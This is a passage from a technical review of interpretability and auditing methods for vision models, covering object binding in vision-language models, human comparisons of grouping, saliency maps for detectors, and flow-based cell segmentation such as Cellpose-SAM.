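Because D is an average over images with different objects, it can't depend on any one colour or shape. Qwen2-VL therefore uses image position as an index, much as centre offsets use position to assign pixels to objects. The model's designers didn't build in this index, and it isn't visible in the model's answer. The plots suggested the mechanism, but only the interventions showed that the model relied on it.

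### When the index fails

Binding errors are more common when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues tested the model on grids of nine objects. Its internal vectors represented position less clearly when the objects combined only three colours and three shapes than when every object had its own colour and shape.

They then tried to repair the errors by replacing the last word's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from images where the objects were distinct and the missing object was in the same place.

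| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of each gap. This is good evidence that poor position information causes some binding errors. However, the method can't correct errors in ordinary use, because the researchers had to supply the correct position. The remaining errors could arise when the model retrieves the features, or when position ID heads after layer 18 add a wrong position again.

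Shared features also interfere with attention. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested the related model Qwen2.5-VL on searches for a target such as a green T. Attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's color or shape, such as a green L or a red T, and less to objects that shared neither.

They also studied Molmo, a model trained to write the coordinates of objects one at a time. Its attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates, most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. They report that training other models to point this way eliminated binding errors on their tasks. Pointing also lets a user compare the written coordinates with the image.

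### Two sources of position

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that the position index comes mainly from the vision encoder, but also from the language model. They showed models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

To change position without changing colour, the researchers replaced image tokens in one image with tokens from another. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second shows them in reverse order. They replaced the tokens of the red square on the left of the first image with those of the red square on the right of the second, and did the same for the blue squares. If the tokens carry position from the vision encoder, the red square now has the code for "right", and the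 answer should change from "red" to "blue".

Exchanging only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but exchanging whole strips, including the background above and below the squares, did. Probes trained to read an object's position from its tokens also detected that position in the background around it. A researcher who looked only at the object's own tokens would therefore have missed much of the information the model uses.

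Cui and colleagues then removed the vision encoder's position information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and taking the background from an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of the language model now changed the answer. The language model can therefore build its own position code when the vision encoder doesn't provide one.

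In a test on natural photographs, the researchers strengthened the vision encoder's position signal by adding the probes' directions to the image tokens. The models had to say, for instance, whether one object was left or right of another.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random directions added | Position directions added | Failures corrected by position directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 57% | 72% | 40% |
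| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 65% | 82% | 54% |

Random directions corrected only 10 and 13 per cent of the failures, so the type of signal matters. But Cui and colleagues chose the edit's strength separately for each question, which allowed several attempts at the right answer. The accuracies in the table also equal the original accuracy plus the corrected failures, so they appear to leave out any correct answers that the edit made wrong. The researchers report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on another. The table is therefore better evidence that the signal affects answers than of how much accuracy a user would gain.

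### Finding an object and relating it to another

Two further studies used interventions to compare tasks. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 on naming objects and drawing boxes around them. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on drawing boxes and judging spatial relations.

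Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's image tokens with an average token that contains no information about the image. InternVL's localization score fell from 72.6 to 11.3 per cent, whereas replacing a random 16 per cent of the tokens lowered it by only about two points. When they copied some of the object's tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted box grew to include the copies. They conclude that the outer limits of the object's tokens determine the box, and that the arrangement of the tokens inside those limits hardly matters.

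That conclusion fits LLaVA better than InternVL. Shuffling the tokens within the object left the smaller LLaVA model's score at 35.3 per cent but reduced InternVL's from 72.6 to 37.7 per cent. The paper's text describes the drop as slight, but that is true only of LLaVA.

Judging a relation requires much less precision. When Liu and colleagues erased the target object's tokens in the same way, Qwen2.5-VL still usually located the target correctly relative to the other object.

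| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL | Target localization | Relation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target object | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target object and a one-token margin | 2.6% | 89.7% |

The model therefore doesn't need an accurate box to judge a relation, but it may still have rough information about where the target was. Cui and colleagues found that background tokens can carry this information. A block of identical average tokens could also mark the target's location. The smaller LLaVA model's results don't help settle this, because its relation accuracy was at chance from the start, at 24.8 per cent.

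Both studies found that a few attention heads produced most of the measured effect, and that each pair of tasks shared few of its most important heads. In InternVL, for example, only one head was among the ten most important for both naming and localization. The tasks still depend on each other, because removing the heads most important for naming damaged localization, and removing those most important for localization damaged relation judgements. Both teams therefore favour the explanation that early processing identifies the relevant objects and more specialised heads then produce a box or a relation. Liu and colleagues used nearly the same methods as Schaumlöffel and colleagues, and one of the same model families, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent approaches would be.

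This order seems to conflict with the one in Assouel and colleagues, whose model finds a position before it retrieves the features. The difference probably comes from the task. When the model is told to draw a box around the dog, it already has the object's identity and must find the position, whereas to complete a caption it must select a position before it can name what is there.

The findings on where the position information comes from are harder to reconcile. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that exact token positions were difficult to decode at the end of the vision encoder but easier inside the language model, and concluded that the language model rebuilds them. Cui and colleagues could read left, middle and right almost perfectly from the vision encoder's output. These findings can both be right if the encoder preserves the rough order of objects but loses their exact positions.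 The teams also used different models, so running both probes on the same model would be a better test.

Neither comparison of tasks covers the hardest case for binding, where two objects look the same, such as two parked cars of the same model and colour. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only images with a single object of the class they asked about, and Liu and colleagues used pairs of different household objects, so a model could find the right object by its class.

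## Testing groupings from outside

Activation patching and head removal require access to a network's internal values, which the makers of commercial models rarely provide. An outside audit needs only images and the system's answers, or at most a simple readout of its final features. The auditor can compare the system's answers with those people give, or alter the image and record how the answers change.

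### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre. The other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, either on the same object or on a second object that overlapped it. They matched the distances in the same-object and different-object versions so that students couldn't answer from distance alone. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions, making 1,020 trials, and each student saw only one version of each photograph.

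The students answered correctly 90 per cent of the time. Their reaction times are more informative than their accuracy because they vary even among correct trials. Students responded faster when both dots were on the same object. They also took longer when two dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance hardly mattered when the dots were on different objects.

The researchers then tested nine networks. They trained a small two-layer readout on about 30,000 similar trials to output "same" or "different" from the last-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots. They trained a second readout to predict the students' average reaction time on each trial.

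| Network | Training | Grouping accuracy | Correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | No labels | 91.9% | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | No labels | 89.0% | 0.32 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Copied from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.32 |
| MAE ViT-B | No labels | 80.7% | 0.31 |
| DINO ViT-B | No labels | 76.5% | 0.30 |
| ViT-B, larger ImageNet | Class labels | 72.2% | 0.25 |
| ViT-B, standard ImageNet | Class labels | 70.6% | 0.25 |
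| ConvNeXt, larger ImageNet | Class labels | 67.4% | 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt, standard ImageNet | Class labels | 60.0% | 0.20 |

DINOv3 was slightly more accurate than the average student, but the students had to answer quickly while keeping their eyes on the central dot. MAE again did better than the supervised transformers, this time with a trained readout, so using plain similarity can't be the only reason for the disagreement over MAE.

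Reaction times are noisy, so the correlations need a reference point. Adeli and colleagues repeatedly split the students into two halves, whose average times correlated at 0.42. A model could score higher than that, because both averages contain noise and a model's predictions don't have to. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a model that predicted the true average times exactly would correlate with either half at about √0.42 ≈ 0.65. DINOv3's score is 83 per cent of 0.42 and a little over half of 0.65.

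The weakest network's grouping accuracy was only 10 points above guessing, yet its correlation with reaction times was 0.20. Features that contain little information about grouping must therefore predict some of what makes a trial slow. The test may also have been too easy for every network, because the paper describes splitting the trials, not the photographs, into training and test sets, so the same photograph with the same central dot could appear in both.

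### Copying the similarities between patches

To find out what drives the agreement with people, Adeli and colleagues measured how well the similarity of patches follows the outlines of objects. In each photograph, they computed the cosine similarity between the central patch and every other patch, then tried every possible cut-off for separating the object from the rest. The resulting score, called AUC, is the probability that a random patch on the object is more similar to the central patch than a random patch elsewhere. If three patches on the object have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two patches elsewhere have 0.5 and 0.2, the object's patch is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

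The nine networks' ranking by AUC correlated at 0.95 with their ranking by agreement on reaction times. But four of the networks learned from some version of DINO, so the nine aren't independent cases. Networks with a higher AUC may also be better in other ways.

The researchers therefore changed the similarities directly. They retrained the last block of each of four supervised networks to match DINOv3's Gram matrix, which lists the similarity of every pair of patches in an image, while still classifying ImageNet photographs. Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points. For the two transformers, agreement on reaction times, as a share of the 0.42, rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one and 0.70 in the other. As a control, they trained the same two transformers to match DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image instead, and agreement stayed at 0.59 and 0.58.

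This is stronger evidence than the correlation across networks, because the researchers changed the training while keeping each network's design the same. But it doesn't show that grouping information caused the gain. The similarities between all pairs of unit vectors determine the vectors, except for a rotation or reflection of the whole set. A network that matched the Gram matrix perfectly would therefore copy almost everything in DINOv3's patch embeddings for that image, including information about class and texture. The control shows that the gain comes from the patches and not from the summary vector. A more specific test would be to alter the target matrix so that it groups two neighbouring objects together, then check whether the retrained network also groups them together.

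### Right answers, different mistakes

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models four tasks that people had done in earlier studies. The models had to name the object in a black silhouette, pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects, and count the groups of same-coloured points in a scatterplot. The newest models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

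On silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the ten people in the original study, who were right 71.9 per cent of the time. Many of these leads are uncertain because there were only 80 test images. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy lies entirely above 71.9 per cent for only about a dozen of the 34 models.

Athreya and Malladi also measured error consistency, which is high when a model and people fail on the same images:

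κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model each get eight of ten images right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of images. With accuracy fixed at 80 per cent, κ depends on how many errors they share. If they share both, they agree on all ten images and κ is 1. If they share one, they agree on eight and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.38. If they share none, they agree on six and κ is −0.25.

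The average κ between two people was 0.49. Only four of the 34 models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, at 81.2 against 77.5 per cent, but its κ was only 0.33. κ also varied widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81, so matching the average doesn't make a model indistinguishable from a person.

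These results are compatible with those from the two-dot task. A filled silhouette already stands apart from its background and has an unbroken outline, so the model has to recognise a shape but do little grouping. Counting coloured groups is closer to grouping, but Athreya and Malladi didn't have people's individual answers to compare with the models'. The models' rankings also differed between tasks, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.62, so human-like answers on one task are weak evidence of human-like answers on another.

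BEiT counted the coloured groups correctly 92.5 per cent of the time through a readout trained for that task, while the best of the commercial models, answering in words, reached 75 per cent. Because the readouts differ, this comparison can't show which model organises the points better.

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key, and κ shows whether the model fails on the same items as people. The readout learned from people's reaction times, so its correlation with those times shows only that the network's features contain information about which items are slow for people. Those items may not be difficult for the network. A model can also agree with people for the wrong reasons, for instance by relying on colour where people rely on an edge.

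### Changing the evidence while keeping the surroundings

Another approach tests what a network's output depends on. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li and colleagues hid one arm of a cross from MAE and had it fill in the gap. MAE would draw a straight side if it continued the nearby edges, or restore the arm if it followed the symmetry of the whole shape. Both completions fit the visible pixels equally well.

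The original MAE's output was closer to the symmetrical answer (average squared error 0.05) than to the straight one (0.22). After further training on images that kept some texture and coarse form but broke up the objects, its output was closer to the straight answer (0.007) than to the symmetrical one (0.25). Further training on ordinary photographs did not reverse the result, so the kind of image was responsible. On a circle with lobes, the original MAE's output was only slightly closer to the symmetrical answer (0.05 against 0.07), and the difference was smaller than the variation between versions of the figure, so MAE doesn't follow symmetry as a general rule.

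In a second test, the researchers hid one segment of a broken contour and left its two neighbours unchanged. Rotating five distant segments changed the reconstruction of the hidden one, so the immediate surroundings can't fully determine the output. The evidence for this result comes from example images, and it concerns filling in gaps, not assigning pixels to objects.

### Grouping by question and answer

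Models that mainly answer in text can't easily draw a mask, but they can say whether two pieces of an image belong together. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, used this to test GPT-4o and similar models:

1. Divide the photograph into small regions of similar colour and texture, called superpixels.
2. Start with the superpixel under a chosen point.
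3. Ask the model which neighbouring superpixels belong to the same object, and add them.
4. Repeat until the model adds nothing more.

On 100 COCO photographs, GPT-4o's masks had an average overlap (IoU) of 59.1 per cent with the true objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 55.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.7 and Qwen2-VL 21.6. SAM 2 scored 80.9 on its own and 72.4 when restricted to the same superpixels and steps. Perfect answers to every question would have scored 81.8, so the procedure accounts for only part of GPT-4o's errors.

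The procedure can also magnify small errors. If a model answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 in a row right. One wrong "yes" where two bumpers meet lets the region spread over the whole second car, as a gap in a watershed boundary does. Low overlap might therefore come from a few wrong answers at boundaries. The list of answers would show where the region crossed over, but not why the model answered "yes" there.

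Ramachandran and colleagues chose photographs in which SAM gave consistent masks for different clicks on the same object, which probably favours SAM in the comparison. Scores also depend on how a model is prompted. On semantic segmentation, a related task, GPT-4o scored 41.7 with a series of small questions but only 25.8 with a single prompt. The scores are best used as a 2025 baseline, because Athreya and Malladi's newer models did different tasks and so don't update them.

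### Hiding parts of the image at random

An attribution map marks the pixels that influenced an answer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made such maps for image classifiers by hiding random parts of the image many times. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) defines a pixel's value as the classifier's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

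An object detector doesn't produce a single score, since it returns many boxes and they move when parts of the image disappear. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, therefore measure how well one chosen detection survives each mask. Their method, D-RISE, compares the chosen detection with every new one and keeps the highest value of

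similarity = IoU of the boxes × cosine similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object at all. The final map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

For example, an image might have four cells in a row, with the left car in cells 1 and 2 and the right car in cells 3 and 4. The table shows how four masks affect the detection of the left car.

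| Visible cells | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Cell 1 is visible in the first two masks, so its value is 0.81 + 0.27 = 1.08. Cell 2 gets 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.01, cell 3 gets 0.27 and cell 4 gets 0.20. The last mask leaves the right car fully visible, but that car's box doesn't overlap the left car's box, so the mask adds nothing. The map can therefore explain the detection of one particular car rather than the class "car".

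The maps separate objects less cleanly when the objects overlap. If two people's boxes have an IoU of 0.3, the second person's detection still scores as a partial match for the first person, even when a mask hides the first person completely. The first person's map then assigns some importance to the second person.

Four masks are far too few in practice, because the result depends on which cells happen to appear together. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000, which took about 70 seconds per image with one detector and 170 with another. The masks have soft edges. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, reports that soft edges make the maps smoother and agree better with human explanations. Smoother maps are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

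D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector never produced. When a detector missed a backpack, the map for the missing box highlighted the straps, so the detector did respond to part of the object. In another image, the detector drew too large a box around an umbrella. Subtracting the map for the correct box from the map for the predicted box highlighted the handle. An auditor could compare maps in the same way when a detector draws one box around two cars.

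### Checking the map

The deletion check removes pixels from most to least important and records how quickly the detection disappears. Suppose the left car's detection scores 0.90 with all four cells visible. If the map ranks the cells 1, 2, 3, 4, the scores during deletion might be 0.90, 0.30, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.24. With the opposite ranking, they might be 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.35 and 0, an average of 0.59. A lower average means a better map. The insertion check starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better.

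Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two gradient methods designed for classifiers. D-RISE was clearly better on insertion (0.56 against 0.46 and 0.41), but it barely beat the better gradient method on deletion, where lower scores are better (0.044 against 0.046). Both checks favour D-RISE somewhat, because they score images with missing pixels by the same similarity formula that D-RISE uses to build its maps.

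The randomization check replaces the detector's trained weights with random ones. If the saliency map hardly changes, it must reflect features of the image, such as edges, rather than what the detector learned. D-RISE's maps became unintelligible, so the method passed. This shows that its maps depend on the trained weights, but it doesn't show that the original map ranked the pixels correctly.

A more demanding check is to plant a known cause of detections and see whether D-RISE finds it. The researchers trained a detector on images with a coloured dot at a corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. When they later moved the dot onto background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot.

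### Gradients for one instance

*ODAM* (2023) uses gradients instead of masks. A gradient, as *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) explains, is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes, and its sign shows whether the output rises or falls as that value increases. ODAM computes gradients at an intermediate layer for one detection at a time, which gives a separate heat map for each instance and each of its predicted attributes.

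A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a detector is fully confident whenever at least one of a car's two headlights is visible. Dimming one headlight slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero at both. Random masks that independently hide each headlight half the time reveal that both matter, because the average confidence is 1 when a given headlight is visible and 0.5 when that headlight is hidden.

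ODAM also has an optional training scheme that makes the maps of different objects less alike and the maps of repeated detections of one object more alike. The resulting maps help remove duplicate boxes. But because this training directly encourages separate maps, they are weaker evidence that the detector separates two cars.

### Attribution for masks

For segmentation, the map has to explain a region instead of a box. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) measure the average probability of the target class within its region, then hide the 20% of the region's pixels that the map ranks highest. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the relative drop is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. They repeat this with the top-ranked 20% of pixels outside the region. If that lowers the probability within the region from 0.80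 to 0.76, the relative drop is 0.05. Leakage is the outside drop divided by the inside drop, which here is 0.05 / 0.375, or about 0.13.

Maps made by hiding parts of the image did best on the deletion test, while maps from gradients were faster to compute and changed less when the researchers disturbed the image slightly. Combining the two kinds of map gave better deletion results than the better gradient method in all 17 runs. The methods ranked differently on the insertion test, so which one looks best can depend on the test.

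Leakage is harder to interpret. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate map should highlight the water. Hiding the water then lowers the boat's probability, which worsens the map's score on the benchmark. Sakib and colleagues also tested only three convolutional networks, so their results might not carry over to transformers such as Mask2Former. They treated each class as one region, so two touching cars would count as a single target.

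*SAM-Sode* (2026) uses SAM 3, a segmentation transformer, to clean up an explanation map for a bacteria detector. It gives SAM 3 the map's important points and the detector's box, then uses the resulting mask to filter the map. One of its scores compares the box around the mask with the true box. A high score could mean only that SAM 3 outlines bacteria well, regardless of what the detector relied on.

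### Covering the bridge

None of these maps directly shows why a system joined two regions. Suppose a system merges two parked cars, and the map for the merged mask highlights both cars and the dark shadow between their bumpers. The shadow may have linked the cars, or it may only have helped the system recognise a car. The map gives each pixel one number, averaged over many masks or computed for a tiny change, so it can't show whether the shadow matters only when both cars are visible.

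A paired edit tests the link itself. The auditor picks a point on the left car, away from the contact, and measures how much of the right car falls in the same mask. Then the auditor covers the bridge between the cars, here the shadow, and measures again. A control image has a patch of the same size and filling at the left car's far end. The results might be:

| Image | Share of the right car in the left car's mask |
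|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Bridge covered | 0.10 |
| Control patch covered | 0.85 |

Covering something at all lowers the share by 0.05, and covering the bridge lowers it by 0.80, so the bridge's own effect is about 0.75. If the share had stayed near 0.90 in all three images, the system would have been joining the cars for another reason, such as their matching paint. The reverse test is to add a shadow between two cars that the system separates correctly and see whether it merges them.

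The covering patch can cause a false result by adding new edges. Repeating the edit with several fillings helps to check for this, as does drawing a thin line across the bridge while leaving most of the shadow visible. If the line alone separates the cars, the new edge may be responsible. The auditor should also cover the middle of a single car. A watershed method would probably split it, whereas a method that predicts object centres could still join the two ends. If a system splits single cars as readily as merged ones, the first result is weak evidence of how it tells neighbours apart.

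The same approach can separate texture from shape in Segment Anything. An auditor can click on the front of a car, then repaint its rear with the texture of the road while keeping the outline visible. If the mask now stops where the texture changes, texture outweighed the outline in that image. To draw a general conclusion, the auditor would need many pairs of original and edited images, with different objects and textures. These edits show which evidence changes the grouping, but finding the part of the network that uses that evidence requires internal interventions such as removing attention heads.

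## What explicit geometry makes checkable, and what it does not

Suppose a program that counts cells draws one mask around two touching cells. Covering the contact between them would show whether the merge depends on it. If the program groups pixels by offsets, flows or distances, it also computes an intermediate result that someone can inspect directly. Five tests help to judge what such a result is worth:

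1. Can a person read it?
2. Does a known rule turn it into the grouping?
3. Does it reveal what type of error occurred?
4. Can someone edit it and predict the result?
5. Does it explain why the network produced it?

### One mask around two cells

Cell A has its centre at (30, 40) and cell B at (50, 40). Both have a radius of 10 pixels, so they touch at (40, 40). The program detects both centres but assigns all the pixels to A.

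The pixel at (46, 40) lies on B and should have the offset (4, 0), but the network predicted (−15, 1). Its vote therefore lands at (31, 41), which is 1.4 pixels from A's centre and 19 from B's. Drawn as arrows over the image, the offsets on B all end near A's centre. Changing this pixel's offset to (4, 0) moves its vote to B's centre and assigns the pixel to B. Correcting the other offsets on B in the same way splits the mask, and we can work out the result without rerunning the network.

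A missing centre would produce the same mask, but B's votes would collect around (50, 40), and adding a centre there would correct the mask. A reader can distinguish these two errors from the vote plot but not from the mask.

However, the plot doesn't show why the network predicted (−15, 1). The border between the cells may have been so faint that it looked like a crease in a single cell. Training may have biased the network toward larger cells in images with this stain, or annotators may have merged similar pairs in the training images. The arrows would look the same in all three cases. The network computes them from learned features with no stated meaning, like those in other vision networks. To find the cause, someone would have to darken the border or change the network's internal activity and see whether the arrows turn.

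### The same error in other systems

A system that groups pixels by tags would merge the cells if their tags were too close, for example 1.0 and 1.4 with a bandwidth of 0.5. Adding 2 to all of B's tags would separate them, provided that no other cell has a tag near 3.4, so the effect of this edit is predictable too. But a single pixel's tag can't be checked by itself, because 3.4 is no more correct than 1.4.

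In Mask2Former, the error would be a single query whose mask covers both cells. The model still computes the mask from the query by a known rule, but the query has no position or size entry that someone could correct, and a second query would have to cover B.

*CellSAM* (2025) produces readable geometry at an intermediate step. Its detector finds a box around each cell, and SAM turns each box into a mask. If one large box covers two cells, replacing it with two small ones would probably separate them, but nobody could work out the new masks by hand, because a learned decoder produces them.

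A same-object probe might give a high score to a pair of patches on different objects. The network doesn't use the probe, so the error may be only in the probe. Edits to decoded signals have had mixed results. Correcting DINOv2's binding information helped only a little, while editing position information in Qwen2-VL usually redirected its answers.

| Test | Offsets, flows and distances | Learned vectors | Queries and slots | Decoded transformer signals |
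|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, as arrows or maps | Only the distances between vectors | The masks, but not the vectors | Only through a probe |
| Does a known rule produce the grouping? | Yes | Yes, once someone sets the bandwidth | Partly: the last step is known, but the division of objects among queries is learned | No, unless someone adds a readout |
| Does it reveal the type of error? | Often | It shows that two objects are too close | It shows merged or duplicate masks | Rarely, because the probe may be wrong |
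| Is an edit predictable? | Yes | Yes, but there is no correct value to restore | Rarely | Sometimes, on average over many images |
| Does it explain its own cause? | No | No | No | No, though interventions can supply part of the answer |

### What the arrows guarantee

The main argument for geometry is that it gives a faithful explanation, one that describes the calculation that produced the output. The masks depend only on the classes, centres and offsets that the network predicts. The pixel at (46, 40) was assigned to A because its vote landed nearer to A's centre than to B's, and this explanation is true by construction. With a heat map, researchers have to test whether the highlighted pixels affected the output.

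Geometry also makes automatic checks possible. Cellpose-SAM, a 2025 version of Cellpose, returns its flows with its masks, as the tutorial *Image Segmentation with CellPose-SAM* shows. The program can compute the flows a finished mask should have and measure how much they differ from the flows the network predicted. A settings file for running the program, bgruening's *cellpose.xml* (2026), includes a threshold for this error, and the program keeps only cells whose error is below it.

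The check tests whether a mask agrees with the flows, which may be wrong. If a mask covers two cells whose arrows lead to two separate points, the flows don't fit one large cell and the check can remove the mask. But if the arrows on both cells lead smoothly to one point, the merged mask fits the flows well and passes.

In their master's thesis, *Adapting Without Forgetting*, Haraldsson and Widengård (2026) used Cellpose-SAM's maps to diagnose several errors. In one image of very large cells, the program found none. The flow and cell-probability maps showed that the network was responding to small round specks instead, which suggested that cell size was a likely cause. When they entered the cells' average diameter, 139.8 pixels, the program found most of them. Cellpose's guide to its networks, *Models*, supports this explanation, since it gives the training cells' diameters as only 7.5 to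 120 pixels. The maps helped to suggest the cause, but confirming it required a change to the input.

Another image shows how two maps can locate an error better than one. The original network and a version that Haraldsson and Widengård had trained further gave one cell similar probabilities, but only the retrained network produced clear flows there and found the cell. The original had partly detected the cell but failed to group its pixels. In the opposite corner, both networks responded to something that wasn't a cell, and the retrained network's stronger response caused a false detection. The maps show where the responses differed, but not which learned features caused the difference.

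### Same flows, different networks

The most serious objection to the argument for geometry is that geometry explains only the last step. Cellpose-SAM shows this because it replaces most of Cellpose's network but keeps the flows. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026) describes how Cellpose-SAM discards SAM's mask decoder and keeps its image encoder, a pretrained vision transformer. An added layer converts the encoder's output into vertical flows, horizontal flows and cell probabilities. Cellpose's usual procedure then follows the flows to form the masks.

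In June 2026, Cellpose released further versions that replace SAM's encoder with DINOv3 and still form masks from flows. A person can read the flow arrows from all these networks the same way, although SAM was trained on annotated masks and DINOv3 was trained without labels.

*Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (Archit and Pape, 2026) compares several systems on 36 collections of microscope images, nine in each of four groups. It uses the score Schmidt and colleagues used for StarDist, averaged over ten overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

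| System | How it forms masks | Cells, unstained or brightfield | Cells, fluorescence | Nuclei, fluorescence | Nuclei, tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellpose 3 | Flows from a convolutional network | 0.424 | 0.218 | 0.438 | 0.155 |
| Cellpose-SAM | Flows from SAM's encoder | 0.544 | 0.363 | 0.483 | 0.418 |
| µSAM, watershed | Distances and a fixed rule | 0.480 | 0.347 | 0.513 | 0.390 |
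| µSAM, prompts | Distances, then a learned decoder | 0.541 | 0.344 | 0.518 | 0.398 |
| CellSAM | Boxes from queries, then a learned decoder | 0.380 | 0.272 | 0.386 | 0.277 |
| SAM 3 | Queries | 0.269 | 0.143 | 0.255 | 0.331 |

For tissue slides, the µSAM rows show PathoSAM, a network of the same design trained on such slides.

Cellpose 3 and Cellpose-SAM both use flows, but they score 0.155 and 0.418 on tissue slides. Cellpose-SAM has a new encoder and also had a larger training set, so the encoder may not account for the whole gain. Cellpose-SAM did worse than Cellpose 3 on four of the nine collections of fluorescent nuclei. Since both systems use much the same readout, most of these gains and losses must come from the encoder and its training, and we can't explain them from the flows.

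The preprint *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* found a similar pattern in fluorescence images of cultured cells. Cellpose-SAM, µSAM and CellSAM produced about as many masks as the human annotators, although they form masks in three different ways. An older Cellpose network with the flow readout often outlined only the nuclei. A plot of its flows could show that the arrows covered too small an area, but it could not show the cause, which was probably the strong nuclear stain.

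### What a fixed rule costs

A known rule also brings assumptions about shape, which is why the original Cellpose split long bacteria. Haraldsson and Widengård noticed that the flows of their retrained Cellpose-SAM didn't fully meet at one point in some elongated cells. They suggest that flow arrows pointing towards the nucleus may have conflicted with arrows pointing towards the middle of the whole cell. *SAMCell* describes a SAM-based system that predicts distance maps, and lists cells with complex shapes, such as dividing cells, as a reason to improve the step that turns those maps into masks.

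Archit and Pape measured the effect of replacing part of a fixed rule with a learned decoder. They used two readouts on the same µSAM network without retraining it, so any difference in the results comes from the readouts. The network predicts maps of which pixels lie on cells and how far each pixel is from its cell's centre and edge. Both readouts apply cut-offs to these maps and find the connected regions that remain.

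The older readout uses each region as the starting point for a watershed, so every cell needs exactly one region. The newer readout places a click at the point in each region farthest from its edge, then passes the clicks to µSAM's learned mask decoder. Several clicks on one cell are acceptable because a later step deletes overlapping masks.

The learned decoder raised the average score on unstained and brightfield cells from 0.480 to 0.541. Excluding one collection, on which the score rose from 0.387 to 0.701, roughly halves the average gain, to 0.030. On two collections of bacteria, the scores rose from 0.599 to 0.651 and from 0.497 to 0.586. In the other three groups, the averages changed by less than 0.01, and fluorescent cells scored slightly lower.

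This fits the idea that a fixed rule reduces accuracy most on long or irregular cells and little on compact nuclei, but Archit and Pape didn't sort the cells by shape. The newer readout is also harder to check. If a mask covers two cells, someone can see where the clicks fell but can no longer use a known rule to trace each pixel to a starting region.

### A small network in place of the ellipse

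*InstanSeg* (Goldsborough, Philps and colleagues, 2024) kept seeds and offsets but replaced the rule that connects them. Earlier methods of this type used a Gaussian function, which lowers a pixel's probability of belonging to an object as its vote moves away from the object's seed. If the Gaussian has a width of 5 pixels, the probability falls to 0.5 at 5.9 pixels from the seed. A reader can draw this limit as a circle, or as an ellipse if the width depends on direction.

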